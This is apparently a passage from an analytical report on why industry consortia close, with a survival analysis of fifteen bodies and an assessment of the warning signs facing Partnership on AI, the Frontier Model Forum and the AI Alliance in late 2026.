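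A lawsuit ended the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in two days. The World Federation of Advertisers set it up in 2019 to help advertisers keep their ads away from harmful material online. Elon Musk's company X sued on 6 August 2024, alleging an illegal boycott. On 8 August, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* (Webster, 2024) reported that GARM would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the case. The federation survived and still defended GARM's tools as "voluntary and pro-competitive" in a statement to The Current (*‘A dangerous precedent’*, 2024). No court had ruled on whether GARM had done anything wrong.

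Regulators stopped the Libra Association before it launched its product. Facebook and 27 partners announced the association in June 2019 to run a digital currency. Central banks and finance ministries objected almost immediately, and the association cut back its plans, changed its name to Diem, and moved from Switzerland to the United States. In January 2022 it sold its technology to Silvergate Bank for about $182 million and began to wind down. Its chief executive said talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead. Silvergate closed the next year. Other digital currencies still use Move, the programming language that Facebook's engineers wrote for Libra.

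A consortium can close because it succeeded, as the Global Climate Coalition did, and its success may leave the public worse off. Oil, car and other companies used the coalition from 1989 to lobby against mandatory cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, and early the next year the coalition shut down, saying it had served its purpose. Several of its member trade associations kept lobbying under their own names.

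### Open but idle

Some consortia never formally close. Suppose the Dosage League still has a website, collects dues and holds a reception every spring, but published its last test three years ago. It would appear as active in a list of consortia, even though it no longer does what its members founded it to do.

The League's tax returns would reveal that it was inactive. A scorer can call a consortium idle if it keeps spending for two years and nobody can find a new document, test, software release or grant from it. News posts about events and new members don't count. The two-year limit is arbitrary, but a shorter one would wrongly include consortia in the middle of a long study. A consortium with confidential work could avoid the label by publishing a few totals for that work.

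Founders may also have little reason to close an idle body, because closing it attracts attention and keeping it open costs little. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations in response to public worry. If a body was founded for that reason, announcing it achieves its main purpose.

None of the three AI consortia is idle by this measure. But a consortium can be active overall and idle on one promise, as the Forum has been with its library of tests.

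### How long consortia last

The table covers fifteen bodies. Ages for those still open are calculated to 5 December 2026. Ages are rounded to whole years where only the year of an event is clear.

| Consortium | Started | Ended | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | Open | 1.0 |
| Libra, later Diem, Association | June 2019 | January 2022 | 2.6 |
| AI Alliance | December 2023 | Open | 3.0 |
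| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Open | 3.4 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | April 2021 | October 2025 | 4.5 |
| GARM | June 2019 | August 2024 | 5.1 |
| C2PA | February 2021 | Open | 5.8 |
| Open Software Foundation | May 1988 | February 1996 | 7.8 |
| Partnership on AI | September 2016 | Open | 10.2 |
| Global Climate Coalition | 1989 | 2002 | 13 |
| MCC | 1982 | 2000 | 18 |
| FS-ISAC | 1999 | Open | 27 |
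| SEMATECH | 1987 | 2015 | 28 |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | 1994 | Open | 32 |
| INPO | 1979 | Open | 47 |

SEMATECH ended by merging into a New York state university. W3C writes standards for web pages, and the Agentic AI Foundation, the youngest of the three, looks after shared software for AI agents.

The seven consortia that ended lasted a median of 7.8 years, but that figure ignores those still running, such as INPO, which has lasted 47 years. Treating all fifteen as if they had closed today also gives a median of 7.8 years, and is just as wrong, because it counts the Forum's 3.4 years so far as its full lifespan.

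The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which comes from medical research, handles this. Each living body counts among those at risk up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation, without counting as an ending. At each age when something did end, we work out what share of the bodies still under observation carried on, then multiply those shares together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every ending up to age t

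Here d is the number of bodies that ended at a given age and n is the number under observation just before it.

Diem ended when it was 2.6 years old. Of the 14 bodies tracked to that age, the other 13 continued. The Agentic AI Foundation is not counted among them because it has not yet been observed past age one. The AI Alliance and the Forum have not yet been observed to 4.5 years, the age at which the banking alliance ended, so the count at that age is 11, including the banking alliance.

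| Age | What ended | Under observation | Share that carried on | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Diem | 14 | 13/14 | 93% |
| 4.5 | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 11 | 10/11 | 84% |
| 5.1 | GARM | 10 | 9/10 | 76% |
| 7.8 | Open Software Foundation | 8 | 7/8 | 66% |
| 13 | Global Climate Coalition | 6 | 5/6 | 55% |
| 18 | MCC | 5 | 4/5 | 44% |
| 28 | SEMATECH | 3 | 2/3 | 30% |

About two thirds of the bodies reach ten years, and the estimated share still surviving first falls below half at 18 years. A body that has already lasted as long as the Forum has an estimated 72 percent chance of reaching ten years (0.665 ÷ 0.929), compared with 66.5 percent for a new one.

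These numbers illustrate the method and are not suitable as a forecast, because the sample is hand-picked. Most of the bodies that ended were chosen because their endings were well documented and different from one another, which lowers the estimate. The old survivors were chosen because they are famous, which raises it. Consortia that closed without leaving a trace are missing.

The estimated share of bodies that survive ten years is sensitive to small changes in the list. Removing Diem, the banking alliance and GARM raises it from 66 to 88 percent. Adding three bodies that closed after six years instead lowers it to 51 percent. Even if the list were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 39 to 94 percent.

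The ten-year figure also depends on definitions, and is 76 percent if a merger doesn't count as an ending. Counting the AI Alliance's age from its incorporation in June 2025 changes the result by less than half a percentage point. The method also assumes that young bodies face the same risks at each age as older ones did. That is doubtful because three of the last four endings in the table happened within six years of launch, and two of those involved accusations under antitrust law.

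Published survival figures for standards consortia are hard to find. A researcher could produce some with fairly little work by using ConsortiumInfo, a public directory of standards bodies that the lawyer Andrew Updegrove has long kept. She could draw 100 names at random from an old copy and check which still operate. The copy needs to be old because a current one may leave out bodies that have closed.

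### Signs that came first

Six changes often look like warnings that a consortium will end. For each change, the table lists consortia that ended afterward and consortia that carried on, meaning they are still open or lasted at least ten more years.

| Sign | Came before an ending | Body carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Founders or large members leave | Diem, Global Climate Coalition, Net-Zero Banking Alliance | SEMATECH, Partnership on AI |
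| Budget shrinks | MCC | SEMATECH, Partnership on AI |
| Mission narrows | Open Software Foundation, Diem, Net-Zero Banking Alliance | W3C |
| Output slows | No reliable counts | Internet Engineering Task Force |
| New host or legal form | Diem, Global Climate Coalition | W3C |
| Another body has the same members | Open Software Foundation | W3C, Partnership on AI |

In total, the signs appeared ten times before a body ended and nine times in bodies that carried on. The real share of false alarms is probably higher, because people look for warnings after a body has closed and seldom write about the troubles of one that recovered.

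W3C had three of the six signs, yet it still publishes standards on accessibility and many other subjects. In 2004, its members Apple, Mozilla and Opera started a separate group to develop HTML, the language of web pages. W3C handed the main HTML standard over to that group in 2019. In 2023, it moved from several host universities and research institutes to a nonprofit of its own.

Departures are a stronger warning sign when several companies leave at once for the same reason. Seven of Libra's 28 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, left within about ten days in October 2019. The six US banks left the banking alliance in little more than a month. Three of SEMATECH's 14 founders left in 1992 and 1993, but it operated for another two decades, even after its government subsidy ended.

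Of the signs considered here, a narrower mission has the best record. Three of the four consortia that narrowed their missions ended, though that is a very small sample. This sign also tends to come late. The banking alliance made its guidance more flexible in April 2025, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), but the big American banks had already left. Libra's scaled-down plan came six months after its wave of departures.

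GARM showed none of the six signs, as far as the public record shows. The warning came from outside, when a congressional committee held a hearing on "collusion" in GARM a month before X sued, according to SiliconANGLE's *Advertising coalition disbands after lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X* (2024). Anyone watching a consortium should therefore also follow hearings and lawsuits, and ask whether the consortium has enough money to defend itself.

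### The three AI consortia in late 2026

| Sign | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders or large members leave | Baidu, 2020 | None | None confirmed |
| Budget shrinks | Revenue fell between 2020 and 2023, then recovered | No, it grew | No public accounts |
| Mission narrows | No clear sign | Yes | Partly |
| Output slows | No clear sign | No | Possibly |
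| New host or legal form | No | No | Yes, in 2025 |
| Another body has the same members | Yes, since 2023 | Planned | Yes, since July 2026 |

#### Partnership on AI

Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined the Partnership on AI in October 2018 as its first member from China. It had left by June 2020, and IndiaAI reported that the company blamed financial constraints.

That explanation is questionable. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) used the Partnership's projected revenue of $8.1 million to estimate that each of its 23 for-profit members paid a sum in the low to mid six figures. If companies supplied only 53 percent of that revenue, as they did in 2025, the average payment was about $190,000. Baidu, which had revenue of $15.4 billion in 2019, could afford either sum. It may still have been cutting small costs during the pandemic, but relations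 between the United States and China had also become much worse since it joined.

The Partnership's director said at the time that Baidu hoped to return in 2021, according to a passage quoted on Slashdot. The list of funders and partners in the 2025 annual report includes neither Baidu nor Access Now, which resigned four months after Baidu's exit became public.

Consortia announce arrivals and seldom mention departures, so these losses look minor beside the gains. Partnership on AI says it added 13 partners in 2025 but doesn't say how many left. The only way to get a net figure is to compare lists from different years. All five founders are still listed after ten years, but the list of about 140 names mixes funders with partners and includes Google, Google.org and DeepMind separately, so a listing doesn't prove that a company still pays dues.

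Five of the Forum's six members, all except Anthropic, also belong to the Partnership. The overlap has not visibly harmed the Partnership so far, probably because the two do different work. The Partnership's plan for 2027 to 2031 is fairly broad, with five priorities, but the Partnership says it concentrates on trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. That leaves most of the technical work on dangerous capabilities to others.

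#### Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has gained two members, Amazon and Meta, and lost none. Companies that join must commit to supporting its work financially for at least three years, according to its *Membership* page. If that rule applied from the start, the four founders could not easily have left before July 2026, and Amazon and Meta are committed until May 2027. The lack of departures so far is therefore weak evidence that members are satisfied. Renewals over the next year will be much better evidence.

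No company has joined the Forum since May 2024, although several others now build models that could meet its definition of "frontier". This could mean that the Forum is selective, that outsiders see little benefit, or both.

The more serious sign is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, because the companies behind it, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, make up half the Forum's membership. According to 李, they envisage a body with more power to enforce its standards and a direct part in testing, and some of its planned work overlaps with the Forum's.

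One possible reason the Forum wasn't given the job is that Meta has a seat on its board. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the White House's draft plan for a public-private regulator, according to 李, and the plan stalled. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first. These three companies want stricter rules, and they may find it easier to start again than to persuade a board where Meta, a sceptic, has a vote. This is only an inference from who is involved.

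The two could coexist, with the Authority setting standards and the Forum handling confidential warnings and research. They could also merge, as the Open Software Foundation and X/Open did when their members no longer needed two bodies. The worst outcome for the Forum would be for the three companies to stop funding it. If each member pays a flat fee of $500,000, which is a guess, the three provide $1.5 million of the Forum's $3 million in revenue.

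Shared membership with another consortium is, by itself, a weak sign that a consortium will end. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum and are among the eight founding platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, but the Foundation works on software that lets agents connect to other tools, which the Forum doesn't do.

The Forum's narrower mission is only a mild warning sign, because it had barely started on the objective it dropped. Its output has held steady and its revenue has grown. If someone sued the Forum, its small size would be a problem, as GARM's was. Defending a large antitrust case can cost several million dollars, which could be more than the Forum receives in a year. The subscribers who sued in September 2026 named four companies and not the Forum, but a later plaintiff could name the Forum.

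#### AI Alliance

The AI Alliance has grown every year, though more slowly than at first. Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023) listed over 50 members and collaborators at the launch, and the Alliance had more than 180 organisations by June 2025. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to a briefing in July 2026, gives 205 in 29 countries. The Alliance therefore grew by about seven organisations a month in the first eighteen months and about two a month after that. These are net figures, so they could hide departures, and an organisation that pays nothing has no annual fee to prompt it to reconsider its membership. The number of companies paying dues to the association would be a better measure of commitment, but the Alliance doesn't publish it.

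The Alliance's leadership is harder to interpret. When the Alliance incorporated, it planned for IBM's Anthony Annunziata and someone from Meta to co-chair the boards of both its charity and its association. It still called Annunziata chairman when it announced Project Tapestry in April 2026. But on 29 November, its leadership page listed five people under the charity's board, none of whom worked for IBM or Meta. The five included Yann LeCun, who has left Meta. The page listed no one under the association's board.

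An empty heading suggests that the page is unfinished, so it would be wrong to report that the founders have left. IBM is still involved. The AI Alliance's lead for Europe works at IBM Research in Zurich, IBM hosted a meetup in New York in October, and IBM co-wrote a design for Indian AI systems that the Alliance posted on 5 November. There is less recent evidence of activity by Meta, although the association's page listed both companies as members in July. A dated list of each board's members would clear this up.

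The Global Climate Coalition changed its legal form in 2000, when it stopped accepting individual companies after several had left. The AI Alliance's change in 2025 was very different, because it incorporated while it was growing and said it wanted to raise money. The charity's unsettled tax status is a more practical worry than the incorporation.

The AI Alliance's work has also become more concentrated. In 2025 it named agents, safety and governance, open data and models, and evaluation as its main areas. In the takeaways it published after its July 2026 webinar, it mentioned only one project, Tapestry. It published at least six blog posts between 10 September and 15 October 2025, on subjects from shipping to testing business software, and two in the same weeks of 2026, both about Tapestry. Blog posts are a poor measure of output, and Tapestry is a bigger undertaking than anything in the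 2025 posts. Still, if Tapestry fails to raise the money it needs, the Alliance will have less other work to fall back on than it had in 2025.

The AI Alliance also competes with other groups for its members' time. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to build open security tools, with IBM, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the founding partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). All three also belong to the AI Alliance, which has promised safety and security tools since 2023. Companies can easily pay for two memberships, but their engineers have limited time to divide between projects. Because the AI Alliance depends heavily on staff lent by its members, the first sign of trouble may be fewer code changes from those three companies, long before any of them resigns.
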